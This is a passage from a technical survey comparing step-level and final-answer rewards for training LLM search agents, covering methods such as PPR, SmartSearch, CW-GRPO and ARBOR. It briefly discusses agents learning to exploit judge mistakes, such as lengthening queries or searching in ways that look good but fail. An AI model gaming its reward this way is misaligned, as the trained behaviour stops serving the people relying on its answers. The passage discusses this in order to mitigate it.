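In all of these comparisons, a step earns credit because better answers followed it. A judge can instead assess the step directly, as in PPR (*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, 2025), CW-GRPO (*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), *CriticSearch* (2025) and *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026). These methods differ in what the judge receives and how its verdict affects training.

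| Method | What the judge assesses | What it produces | Where this enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Each turn, against written principles | A score for the turn | A reward at the end of the turn, adjusted for the outcome |
| CriticSearch | Each search, given the whole attempt and the reference answer | A verdict on the search | A reward for the turn |
| SmartSearch | Each query, given the question, the reference answer and the attempt so far | 0 or 1, with an explanation | Choice of training examples, rewriting of queries, and the reward |
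| CW-GRPO | The retrieval and the reasoning in each search round | A contribution factor for the round | A multiplier on the GRPO advantage |

PPR uses an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the task, to judge each step against principles that cover criteria such as formatting, correctness and alignment. Using the model's scores directly as rewards could teach an agent to search in ways that look good but lead to wrong answers. PPR therefore adjusts the scores so that the process reward is never positive when the final answer is wrong and never negative when it is right.

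If the judge's scores run from 0 to 1, a simple rule with this property would be to subtract 1 from them in failed attempts. A query that scores 0.9 would then earn −0.1 in a failed attempt and +0.9 in a successful one, while a query that scores 0.2 would earn −0.8 and +0.2. This limits the damage from the judge's mistakes. But it also brings back some of the credit-assignment problem that step rewards were supposed to solve, because an excellent search earns a negative reward if the agent later misreads the results, and a useless search earns a positive one if the agent guesses correctly.

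*CriticSearch* uses a frozen reasoning model as the judge. The judge is given the finished attempt and the right answer, so it can identify which searches contributed. On the Burma question, it would recognise a passage on Narathu as useful even if the agent hadn't yet identified him as the king's father. The disadvantage is that, with hindsight, the judge may rate a query as useless because it returned nothing, even if it was sensible at the time.

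*CriticSearch* reports that agents trained this way learn to write concise queries that build on one another, for example by splitting a comparison into its parts. This observation comes from selected transcripts, including a pair in which the new agent and Search-R1 answer the same question, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou) opens with an example in which one word in a query changes the search result. The question is which American actor, born on February 15, 1914, stars in *An Annapolis Story*. The agent guesses Kevin McCarthy and searches for his birth date, but the results describe the politician Kevin McCarthy, born in 1965. The agent accepts this and fails to answer the question. When the query includes "actor", the search returns the right man.

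SmartSearch gives each query two scores. The first is for novelty, and a query fails if more than a set number of its documents appeared in earlier rounds. This rule tolerates a few repeats, whereas StepSearch penalises every repeated document. The second score comes from a small model that judges whether the query was necessary and whether the results contained what the agent was looking for. Wen, Dong and Dou train this model to imitate a stronger model's verdicts.

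The judge's explanation is also useful. After an attempt, a model rewrites the low-scoring queries with the explanation as guidance, and the agent continues from the new query. Training uses the scores and rewrites in three stages:

1. The agent imitates attempts that had both correct answers and good queries.
2. It learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, which the rewriting produces.
3. It trains by reinforcement learning, with the query scores as part of the reward.

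Wen, Dong and Dou report that SmartSearch beat all their baselines on four question-answering sets and two web-browsing tasks, and that their ablations support each part of the method. SmartSearch combines imitation, rewriting and step rewards, so its gain over other agents doesn't measure the value of the judge's scores alone.

CW-GRPO scores each attempt by exact match, then uses the contribution factors to redistribute the attempt's advantage among its rounds. The judge gives no reward of its own. If a correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and its three rounds have factors of 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, the rounds get +2.60, +0.52 and +2.08. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents* presents this as an alternative to learning a "fallible critic". The judge is fallible too, but its mistakes can only shift credit between rounds, not reward a wrong answer.

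If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58, multiplying that advantage by a larger factor for the most useful round would punish that round the most. SSPO, a related method for agents on the open web, reverses the factor for failed attempts. It comes from Wu, Kuang and colleagues, whose paper has the same title as the source of the Burma example, *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, but is a separate work.

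SSPO uses a copy of the agent as the judge and gives it snippets of supporting evidence that another model has collected. If the copy assigns a higher probability to a step in a failed attempt than the agent did, SSPO reduces the penalty for that step. If the probability is lower, SSPO increases the penalty, up to a limit. It does not adjust successful attempts. Wu, Kuang and colleagues report that SSPO did better after 100 training steps than GRPO did after 200, with about 5% more overhead per step.

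### Noisy answers and mistaken judges

Methods that compare attempts assume that a better step leads to better answers, which is true on average, but any single comparison can mislead. Suppose one query leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the agent continues once from each, the better query scores higher 36% of the time, the worse one scores higher 16% of the time, and the rest are ties. Even with 12 continuations from each, the worse query scores higher about one time in nine. Correct guesses from memory add to the noise.

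These errors partly cancel out over many questions, but ties do not. If every attempt at a question fails, neither GiGPO nor Tree-GRPO can give any step credit for finding part of the evidence. PGPO similarly points out that GiGPO's step scores still come from the outcome of the step's own attempt. ASCT has fewer ties because it gives partial credit for answers and penalizes longer searches.

A judge can separate good searches from bad ones even when every answer is wrong. CriticSearch and SmartSearch can do this, and so can PPR, because its scores can still differ within a group of failed attempts. CW-GRPO can't, because it multiplies the advantage, which is zero when every attempt in the group fails.

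A judge's errors may not cancel out across questions. If a judge gives higher scores to long, detailed queries whether or not they work, training will make the agent's queries longer. Even strong judges make mistakes, as the VERITAS check showed, and an agent may learn to exploit those mistakes during training.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. GiGPO adds almost none and Tree-GRPO gets more attempts from the same budget, so of the three only ASCT needs a lot more. Judges add computation that grows with the number of searches. In Tree-GRPO's multi-hop experiments, 180 training steps on 512 questions each, with a budget equal to four attempts per question, would have allowed up to 1.1 million searches. Judging each search separately with a large model would take a lot of computation, which helps explain why SmartSearch trained a small one.

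*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches in a method called PROVER. A judge picks the part of an attempt that seems to have mattered most. The agent then makes fresh continuations, and their results determine how much extra credit that part gets. If the judge picks the wrong part, the mistake mostly wastes computation. The credit still depends on final answers, though, so PROVER needs enough continuations to average out luck.

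## Do step rewards beat final-answer rewards when all else is equal?

Most of the step-reward methods described so far beat a final-answer baseline in the papers that introduced them, but this is weak evidence for step rewards because the method and the baseline usually differ in more than the reward. A better test trains the same model on the same questions with the same search engine and changes only the reward. Three studies come close to this. Two found no reliable advantage for step rewards, and the third found a gain of about three points when it rewarded the query that retrieved the evidence.

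### Why a new method's own paper can't settle the question

Researchers who propose a new reward either copy the baseline's published scores or train the baseline again. Copied scores come from a different set-up, and retrained baselines often score lower than the originals. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, tried to replicate Search-R1 with the same data and search engine. Their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 40.3% exact match, against 43.1% for the best published version at that size. They cite another team whose replication also fell short. A new method that scored 42% would therefore appear to improve on Search-R1 if it were compared with the replication, but not if it were compared with the published score.

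The Search-R1 experiments showed that choices unrelated to the reward can also change scores by several points. The table gives four more examples, all for agents trained only with final-answer rewards. The second-to-last row comes from *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1 by several of the same researchers.

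| Change | Source | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes search calls in a format it already knows, not in Search-R1's tags | Zhao and colleagues, 8B | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Each training batch has 64 questions instead of 32 | Zhao and colleagues, 7B | 39.6% | 44.9% |
| The search engine uses a faster, approximate index | Jin and colleagues, 7B | 43.0% | 37.9% |
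| The prompt no longer requires reasoning after each search | Xu and colleagues, 7B | 40.3% | 42.2% |

Researchers who tune such settings for their own method but leave the baseline at its defaults can produce a gain of several points even if their reward is no better.

### A bonus for retrieving the answer

Jin, Yoon and colleagues ran the simplest test. They started with agents that earned a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for correct formatting, then added a bonus for retrieving the answer. For an attempt in the correct format, the reward was

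$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_f + \lambda_r & \text{if the answer is wrong but the retrieved text contains the right one} \\ \lambda_f & \text{if the answer is wrong and the retrieved text doesn't contain the right one.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\lambda_r$ was 0.1. The format reward $\lambda_f$ was 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the values that had worked best in an earlier experiment. The smaller model therefore earned 0.2 for a correctly formatted wrong answer without a successful search, 0.3 for one with a successful search, and 1 for a correct answer. The table shows exact match averaged over seven question sets.

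| Model | Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Proximal Policy Optimisation | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B | Proximal Policy Optimisation | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered the average in three of four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. In the worst case, the smaller model scored lower on all seven sets. Jin and colleagues also tried several bonus sizes with the larger model and found that bigger bonuses gave worse results.

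They suggest that the final-answer reward already teaches good searching, because a search that finds the right passage usually leads to a correct answer. A bonus for matching a string could then only pull the agent away from what it would have learned anyway. This fits the results, but the design of the bonus could also explain them. A correct answer earned 1 whether the agent had found it or guessed it, so the bonus gave no reason to search instead of guessing. The bonus also reduced the incentive to read carefully. Once the smaller model had retrieved the right passage, a correct answer earned 0.8 more than a wrong one without the bonus, but only 0.7 more with it.

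Jin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the drop of 4.9 points with the smaller model may partly reflect one bad run. The other three differences are 1.5 points or less. The scores without the bonus come from their format experiments, where they stopped a run early if it collapsed and used the last version before the collapse. The scores can therefore come from different stages of training.

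The format reward had a larger effect. It raised the base 3-billion-parameter model from 0.303 to 0.389 with Proximal Policy Optimisation, and the base 7-billion-parameter model from 0.350 to 0.420 with GRPO. Results for instruction-tuned models ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.5. The reward helps a model that hasn't yet learned to write a valid search call, and adds little once it has.

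### Four methods in one codebase

Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome-only version of Search-R1 with GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, the three step-credit methods from earlier sections that need neither labelled evidence nor a judge. They reimplemented all four in one codebase on top of GRPO, trained them on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions, and used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the missing documents restored. Each agent answered 4,125 test questions four times. The table shows average exact match (%) for three starting models and two search-call formats.

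| Starting model | Search-call format | Final answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Familiar | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Familiar | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1's tags | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Search-R1's tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
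| Qwen2.5-7B, raw pretrained | Search-R1's tags | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Training on final answers alone gave the best result in three of the five settings. In the first row it effectively tied with IGPO, leading by about 15 questions in 4,125. Across the five rows, final-answer training and GiGPO both averaged 44.4, Tree-GRPO 42.6 and IGPO 38.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step credit does not consistently beat a final-answer reward, which is a fair reading of these numbers.

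Step credit's two wins are less secure than they look. In the fourth row, final-answer training trailed Tree-GRPO by 1.7 points with 32 questions per batch. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the batch, the same agent's score rose to 44.93, beating all three step methods. Final-answer training also led at 128 questions per batch, then fell behind GiGPO at 256 and nearly tied with GiGPO and Tree-GRPO at 512. With Qwen3-8B and the familiar format, it led at all five batch sizes. So step credit's win in the fourth row probably came more from the batch size, or from luck in a single run, than from the reward.

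IGPO had the widest range, from near the top to 16 points behind, perhaps because its step scores depend on how well the model reads. The comparison may also be unfair to IGPO. Judging by their published equations, Zhao and colleagues' version differs from the original in that it measures changes in log-probability and normalises the step rewards separately from the answer reward. They also used F1 to score IGPO's final answers during training, but used exact match for their version of Search-R1 and for testing every agent. Xu and colleagues found that training on F1 can, on its own, lower scores by several points.

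Zhao and colleagues also let the learning rate, the size of each update, vary between methods to keep training from collapsing. That is sensible, since a method that collapses can't be compared, but it means the reward was not the only difference between the methods.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 5,679 training questions that could be answered from the original Wikipedia copy. This time IGPO, which uses step credit, came first, ahead of final-answer training by 1.0 and 1.8 points on the two versions of the corpus. But when they trained on all 9,000 questions with the missing documents restored, final-answer training was slightly ahead. Neither kind of reward was consistently better when every training question could be answered.

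### Thirteen versions of one training run

Huang and colleagues varied what earns credit and where the credit goes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, under 13 conditions, all with the same 14,000 questions, five attempts per question and the same training budget. The baseline reward was the F1 of the final answer. The three step signals, described in the section on known evidence, were evidence coverage (Cov), coverage with dependencies (Cov-Dep) and answer match (AM).

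They added each signal in the two ways outlined in the opening section. The first changes the reward for the whole attempt:

$$R_i = r_i + \alpha\sum_t e_{it}, \qquad A_i = z(R)_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the F1 of attempt $i$'s answer and $e_{it}$ is the new progress from its search $t$, as defined earlier. The function $z$ is GRPO's normalisation within the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.25.

The second leaves the answer's advantage alone and adds a term to the words of the query:

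$$A_{ik} = z(r)_i + \lambda\sum_t \mathbf{1}[k \in Q_{it}]\,\frac{L_{it}\,\ell_{it}}{|Q_{it}|}.$$

The index $k$ is a token, and $Q_{it}$ is the set of tokens in query $t$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[k \in Q_{it}]$ is 1 for tokens in that query and 0 for others. $L_{it}$ is the length of the full search call, including the formatting around the query. The value $\ell_{it}$ compares the progress from this search with that of the other attempts at the same step, in units of the group's spread. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

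Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one attempt answers correctly without finding any evidence, and a second finds two of three facts with its first search but answers wrongly. If the other three attempts in a group of five find nothing and answer wrongly, the second attempt has an advantage of −0.45 with the final-answer reward alone and −0.15 with the coverage bonus added to the whole attempt. With query-level credit, $\ell$ is +1.79 for the good search and −0.45 for each of the others. If the query makes up 12 of the 30 tokens in the search call, each of its tokens gains 0.5 × 1.79 × 30/12, or about 2.24, which raises its advantage from −0.45 to +1.79. Training now reinforces the good query and still discourages the wrong answer that followed it. In the successful attempt, the useless query's advantage drops from +1.79 to +1.23, and the other tokens stay at +1.79.

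Without any step signal, the agent averaged 51.25 on F1 and 39.22 on exact match, over 3,197 questions from seven sets. The averages with step signals, in percent, were:

| Signal | F1, whole attempt | F1, query only | Exact match, whole attempt | Exact match, query only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cov | 52.64 | 54.34 | 41.19 | 42.63 |
| Cov-Dep | 52.82 | 52.96 | 41.54 | 41.41 |
| AM | 52.66 | 53.51 | 41.29 | 41.82 |

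All six versions beat the baseline. Crediting the query worked better than crediting the whole attempt, clearly for Cov and less clearly for AM. For Cov-Dep there was hardly any difference, and crediting the whole attempt did better on exact match. The best version gained 3.09 points of F1. Most of this came from multi-hop questions, where it gained 4.81 points, versus 1.23 on single-hop ones. The gain stayed between 2.63 and 3.51 points when Huang and colleagues left out any one question set, so it doesn't depend on a single benchmark.

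The remaining six conditions test why query-level credit works. In two of them, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit among attempts at the same question, so a query could receive credit earned by a query in another attempt. In the other four, they applied the credit only to groups whose answer scores were tied, or only to groups whose scores differed.

| Query-level credit | F1 with Cov | F1 with AM |
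|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Shuffled among attempts | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Only in tied groups | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| Only in groups with differing scores | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| None | 51.25 | 51.25 |

Shuffling the credit lowered the score by 2.12 points with Cov and 3.12 with AM, so most of the benefit comes from crediting the query that helped. If extra variation in the updates were enough to help, as the *CIGPO* results might suggest, shuffled credit should have done about as well as unshuffled credit.

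In tied groups, every attempt gets the same answer score. With Cov, restricting credit to these groups lowered performance by 2.27 points, while leaving them out lowered it by only 0.32. Surprisingly, step rewards helped mainly when the answer scores already differed, even though an obvious argument for them is that they provide a signal when the scores are tied. One reason is that attempts that tie on the answer usually tie on the evidence too. Huang and colleagues had saved 332 tied groups from short training runs, and the attempts differed in Cov-Dep progress in only 63 of them and in AM progress in only 49. When a question is too hard for the agent, all five attempts often find nothing. Limiting credit to tied groups therefore removes most of the credit, so it is hard to tell whether credit in those groups is less useful or just rarer.

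Huang and colleagues report one training run per condition and compare every version with the same baseline run. If that run was unlucky, all six step-reward versions would look better than they are. Shuffled credit gives a rough idea of the noise. It should carry little information about which searches were good, but it scored a point above the baseline with Cov and almost a point below it with AM, so gains of one or two points are hard to interpret. The 3.09-point gain is more convincing, but Huang and colleagues disclose that scores on these seven question sets informed their development decisions, which may have favoured versions that happened to do well on them.

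### Changing the final-answer reward instead

Final-answer rewards also vary in quality, and some improvements to them are as large as the gains from step rewards. Xu and colleagues compared exact match with F1 as the training reward, using Proximal Policy Optimisation and otherwise identical settings. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on both measures when trained on exact match (42.2% exact match and 49.6% F1) than when trained on F1 (39.1% and 47.1%). With the 3-billion-parameter model, the differences were under one percentage point.

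The F1-trained agents were also less stable. When their scores collapsed during training, they answered fewer questions, but their accuracy on the ones they answered stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues explain that no answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so an agent loses nothing by withholding an answer it would have got wrong. But this is also true under exact match, where training was more stable, so it can't be the whole explanation.

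Their remedy was a small penalty:

$$R = \text{F1} - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the agent skipped that action and 0 otherwise. Exact match rose from 39.1% to 42.9% with the larger model and from 28.8% to 32.1% with the smaller one. The search penalty is a step reward of the crudest kind, since it depends on whether the agent searched and not on what it found. Yet the two penalties together gained as much over plain F1 as the best version of Huang and colleagues gained over theirs. Against training on exact match, the advantage shrinks to 0.7 points with the larger model and 2.4 with the smaller. Xu and colleagues did not test the two penalties separately or add them to the exact-match reward, so it remains unclear how much the search penalty contributed.

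This finding matters for the results of Huang and colleagues because their baseline was a plain F1 reward. An exact-match baseline might have been stronger, and part of the gain from coverage might come from making up for a weak outcome reward. There is some evidence against this. Their baseline agent left only 19 of a separate set of 1,200 questions unanswered, so it had not learned to withhold answers. Huang and colleagues also used GRPO, while Xu and colleagues used a different algorithm for their comparison.

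Xu and colleagues also compared training algorithms and report that REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, had the best accuracy with the larger model (43.7%, against 43.3% for GRPO and 42.2% for Proximal Policy Optimisation). However, the first two figures are the mean of the single-hop and multi-hop averages, while the third is the mean over the seven question sets. Averaged over the seven sets, all three algorithms score between 42.2% and 42.5%. GRPO did collapse more often, and REINFORCE used fewer searches. With the smaller model, REINFORCE beat Proximal Policy Optimisation by about three points.

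Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, improved an agent step by step on the live web without rewarding any step within an attempt. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on the F1 of its answers, changed one thing at a time, and repeated most experiments three times. Three changes to training helped:

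- *A model as the judge of the answer.* An inexpensive model decided whether the agent's answer meant the same as the reference. F1 gives both "Bagan dynasty", an alternative spelling of the right answer to the Burma question, and "Konbaung dynasty", a wrong answer, a score of 0.5 against the reference "Pagan dynasty". A judge can tell them apart.
- *A different algorithm.* RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that compares each attempt with the others at the same question, did better than GRPO. Wan and colleagues attribute this to RLOO always learning from attempts by the current version of the model.
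- *Better questions.* They added harder questions and removed faulty ones, then drew 256 attempts at each remaining question and kept only those that the agent sometimes, but not too often, answered correctly. This avoids many tied groups without any step reward.

The starting agent answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly, and the agent with all these changes answered 69.9%. Letting it recover from badly formed search calls at test time raised this to 71.1%. The test covered 1,176 questions from ten sets, some much harder than the usual multi-hop ones. A stronger model from the same family as the training judge graded the answers, which could inflate the score of an agent trained to satisfy a similar judge. But the two judges agreed in 97.6% of cases, and Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the stronger judge's decisions by hand and found strong agreement.

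Wan and colleagues also tested a format reward and found almost no effect. Their starting model was instruction-tuned, so this agrees with the small and mixed effects Jin and colleagues found for such models. They didn't test step rewards for searching, so their results can't show whether those rewards would have added anything. The results do show that a method can beat a plain F1 baseline by a lot for reasons unrelated to steps.

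### Why the comparisons disagree

The three matched comparisons differ in almost everything except their question.

| | Jin and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3B and 7B, raw pretrained | 7B and 8B, mostly instruction-tuned | 4B, instruction-tuned |
| Training questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Three multi-hop sets | Generated from passages in the corpus |
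| Basis of step credit | Answer in the retrieved text | Results of comparable steps, or the model's probability of the answer | Labelled evidence, or answer in the retrieved text |
| Where credit goes | Whole attempt, if the answer was wrong | Individual steps | Whole attempt or query |
| Change in exact match, in points | −4.9 to +0.3 | −15.8 to +3.0 | +2.0 to +3.4 |

The results disagree partly because the papers assigned credit differently. Huang and colleagues got their best result from crediting the query, while Jin and colleagues credited only the attempt as a whole. But Huang and colleagues also tried crediting whole attempts for retrieving the answer, much as Jin and colleagues did, and gained 2.1 points in exact match where Jin and colleagues gained nothing. One difference is that Huang and colleagues gave the bonus for correct answers too. Under their rule, a correct answer with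 the evidence earned 1.25 and a correct answer without it earned 1, so retrieving the evidence always raised the reward.

Crediting individual steps is also not enough, since GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and IGPO all do so and none reliably beat a final-answer reward in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO derive their step scores from final answers, so they redistribute information that the final-answer reward already contains. A check of the retrieved text adds information about the search itself, which may be why all three signals in the experiments by Huang and colleagues helped. Cov-Dep, which also uses the order of the facts, gained less than Cov when the credit went to the query, so more detailed labels did not always help more.

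Data quality probably matters as well. Huang and colleagues built every training question from passages in their corpus, so an agent could always find the evidence. Jin and colleagues used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacks the supporting documents for many HotpotQA questions. An agent can't learn much from a bonus for retrieving the answer when the right document is missing, and the answer string may appear in an irrelevant passage. But Zhao and colleagues restored the missing documents and still found no consistent advantage for step credit, so clean data can't be the whole explanation either.

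The starting model and the amount of training may account for some of the rest. IGPO ranked near the top with Qwen3-8B but failed with a raw pretrained model, so a step reward that suits one model can harm another. Huang and colleagues trained on 14,000 questions, whereas Jin and colleagues trained their baseline agents for up to 600 steps of 512 questions each. If step rewards mainly speed up early learning, they would help more in a short run than in a long one, but none of the three studies varied the length of training to test this.

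Chance is the hardest factor to rule out. Of the five studies, only Wan and colleagues report repeating their training runs, and they tested no step rewards for searching. Zhao and colleagues sampled four answers to each test question, which reduces the noise in testing an agent but not the variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues needed about 30 hours per run, so training their F1 baseline, an exact-match baseline and the query-level Cov agent three times each would take about 11 days on the same hardware. Repeating the runs would give a much better idea of whether the three-point gain is real.

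All three comparisons also used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, a fixed local copy of Wikipedia, and questions with short answers that usually need only a few searches. Final-answer rewards should be most effective on such questions, because a correct answer often comes soon after a good search. An agent that reads dozens of web pages before it answers gets much less information from a single score at the end. Step rewards can help such an agent more, but Cov requires labelled evidence, and nobody has labelled it on the live web.

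## Do step rewards make training cheaper?

Even if a step reward doesn't raise an agent's final score, it could be worth using if the agent reaches that score at a lower cost. Papers often call this sample efficiency, but the term covers three different costs:

- *Questions*, with their reference answers and any labelled evidence.
- *Attempts*, each with its own computation and searches, which cost money on a commercial search engine.
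- *Scoring*, which is almost free for short answers but can be expensive with a judge.

A method can save on one of these and spend more on another.

### How often final answers teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the agent makes $G$ attempts, the probability of a tie is

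$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

which adds the chance that every attempt is right to the chance that every attempt is wrong. The last column of the table gives the average number of attempts the agent must make, in groups of five, to get one group that isn't tied.

| Success rate | Ties with 5 attempts | Ties with 8 attempts | Attempts per untied group of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 85% | 52 |
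| 10% | 59% | 43% | 12 |
| 30% | 17% | 6% | 6 |
| 50% | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 12 |

Ties on easy questions waste computation, but the agent has little left to learn from those questions. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum because it concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. Ties on hard questions are a bigger problem, so step rewards should help most on questions that the agent nearly always fails. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that a larger share of questions with no correct attempt predicts lower performance during training. But a weaker model fails more questions, so this correlation doesn't show that ties cause the lower performance.

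The rare successes on hard questions are also noisy. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ are the numbers of wrong and correct attempts in the group. A single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65. A lucky guess therefore gets the most weight on the questions where the agent is least likely to know the answer.

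The formula applies to one question at a time, so using an agent's average accuracy can be misleading. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the rest, its average is 50%. Applying the formula to that average gives 6% of groups of five tied, but the actual share is 77%.

Developers can reduce this waste without step rewards by making more attempts per question or skipping the questions that produce ties. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that DAPO discards tied groups after the attempts have finished, while another method, GRESO, predicts them beforehand from earlier results. *Selective Rollout* predicts ties from the state of unfinished attempts and stops those attempts early. But skipping a question that the agent always fails doesn't help the agent learn from it.

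### ARBOR: reusing rubrics to break ties

In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often ties occur in search training and used a judge to break them. They trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, after an imitation stage with about 16,000 examples. The agent made eight attempts at each question, with up to ten Google searches per attempt. The reward for each attempt was the F1 score of its answer, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted.

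With this reward alone, 41% to 48% of groups were tied, meaning every attempt got the same score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, every attempt was right in 23.5% of groups, wrong in 14.3%, and given the same partial score in 2.9%. So most ties came from questions that were already easy for the agent.

ARBOR scores attempts against rubrics, which are written criteria for good searching. It builds and uses them as follows:

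1. When attempts at a question get different scores, an external model, Qwen3-Plus, compares the best attempt with the worst and with the runner-up. It then writes up to three draft rubrics about how the agents searched, not whether their answers were right.
2. The judge, also Qwen3-Plus, scores the same attempts with each draft. The software keeps a draft only if its scores differ enough between attempts and don't correlate negatively with F1.
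3. Once eight drafts have accumulated, the model merges them into one or two general rubrics and adds these to a shared store, which holds at most six.
4. For each new group, tied or not, the software picks two rubrics from the store, and the judge compares pairs of attempts on each. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.
5. The software subtracts the group's mean from each attempt's average score, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the attempt's reward. It shrinks negative scores by a further factor of four.
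6. The software removes a rubric if it stops separating attempts or its scores start to correlate negatively with F1.

The most-used rubric, which scored 101 groups, favours attempts that identify the right entity by its standard name before searching for its attributes. On the Burma question, it would favour an agent that identified the monarch as Naratheinkha before looking for his father. The store is necessary because groups that are all right or all wrong have no better and worse attempts to compare, so they can't be used to write their own rubrics.

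The table shows the share of tied groups before and after rubric scoring, and the share of answers that Qwen3-Plus judged correct, averaged over four multi-hop sets. The "no store" version writes rubrics the same way but discards them after scoring the group they came from.

| Model | Ties before | Ties after | GRPO | DAPO | No store | ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 58.6% | 59.6% |
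| 8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| 14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 62.8% |

ARBOR beat GRPO by 2.0 to 4.2 points on this measure and by 1.5 to 2.0 points on exact match. The gains were nearly the same with an independent judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they probably weren't just the result of Qwen3-Plus scoring agents higher when they were trained on its own verdicts. The four test sets have only 725 questions in total. Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation five times but report no repeated training runs.

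It is less clear that breaking ties caused the gains. The version without a store can't score groups that are all right or all wrong, yet it beat GRPO by 3.0 points with the smallest model and 1.6 with the middle one, and lost by 0.7 with the largest. Adding the store gained a further 1.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points, which may come from scoring tied groups or from using better-tested rubrics. In another variant, a model wrote rubrics for each question from the reference answer alone. These rubrics could also score tied groups, but the results against GRPO were +1.3, 0.0 and −4.1 points. So scoring tied groups helps only if the scores are good, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that shuffled credit did little.

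A poor rubric could do the most damage in groups where every attempt gets the same final-answer reward, because GRPO's usual normalisation then makes even a small bonus count as much as a right answer. If every attempt has failed, the group has no correct answer to offset the judge's mistakes.

ARBOR also adds a lot of scoring. The run had 60 steps of 32 questions, with eight attempts per question, for a total of 15,360 attempts. Linking eight attempts takes at least seven pairwise comparisons, so two rubrics for each of the 1,920 groups would need about 27,000 comparisons, each of two full transcripts. Testing the draft rubrics adds more. Liu and colleagues don't report how much money or time this scoring took, and they didn't give the GRPO baseline extra attempts to match it. ARBOR gets more accuracy from the same questions and attempts, but it isn't clear that it makes training cheaper.

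### ReasonRAG: labelling the steps in advance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, make the strongest claim that step rewards reduce the training data needed. Their agent, ReasonRAG, outperformed Search-R1 after training on about 5,000 questions, compared with Search-R1's 90,000. It learned from step labels that GPT-4o had helped produce before training.

To make the labels, they took 9,000 questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and had GPT-4o explore several ways of answering each one. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends either the most promising branch or one that it has rarely tried. Each step is a query, a piece of evidence extracted from the results, or an answer. The value of a partial attempt is

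$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the correctness of the $i$-th continuation, $n_i$ is its total number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a discount of at most 1 that penalizes long attempts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and there are two continuations from each step. If one of them is correct after three steps and the other is wrong, the value is 0.36. If both are correct after five steps, it is 0.59.

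Running every continuation to the end would be slow, so Zhang, Li and colleagues had a language model use the reference answer to estimate the correctness of unfinished attempts. In their examples, the question is whether the director of *Il Coraggio* or the director of *Shark Monroe* died later. An attempt that had only found the director of *Il Coraggio* scored 15 out of 100, partly because it did not cover the other film. A finished attempt with the same first query and evidence scored 88. The first attempt seems to have lost points for being incomplete, although its first step was sensible. This matters less when the alternatives are equally incomplete, because the labels come from comparing steps.

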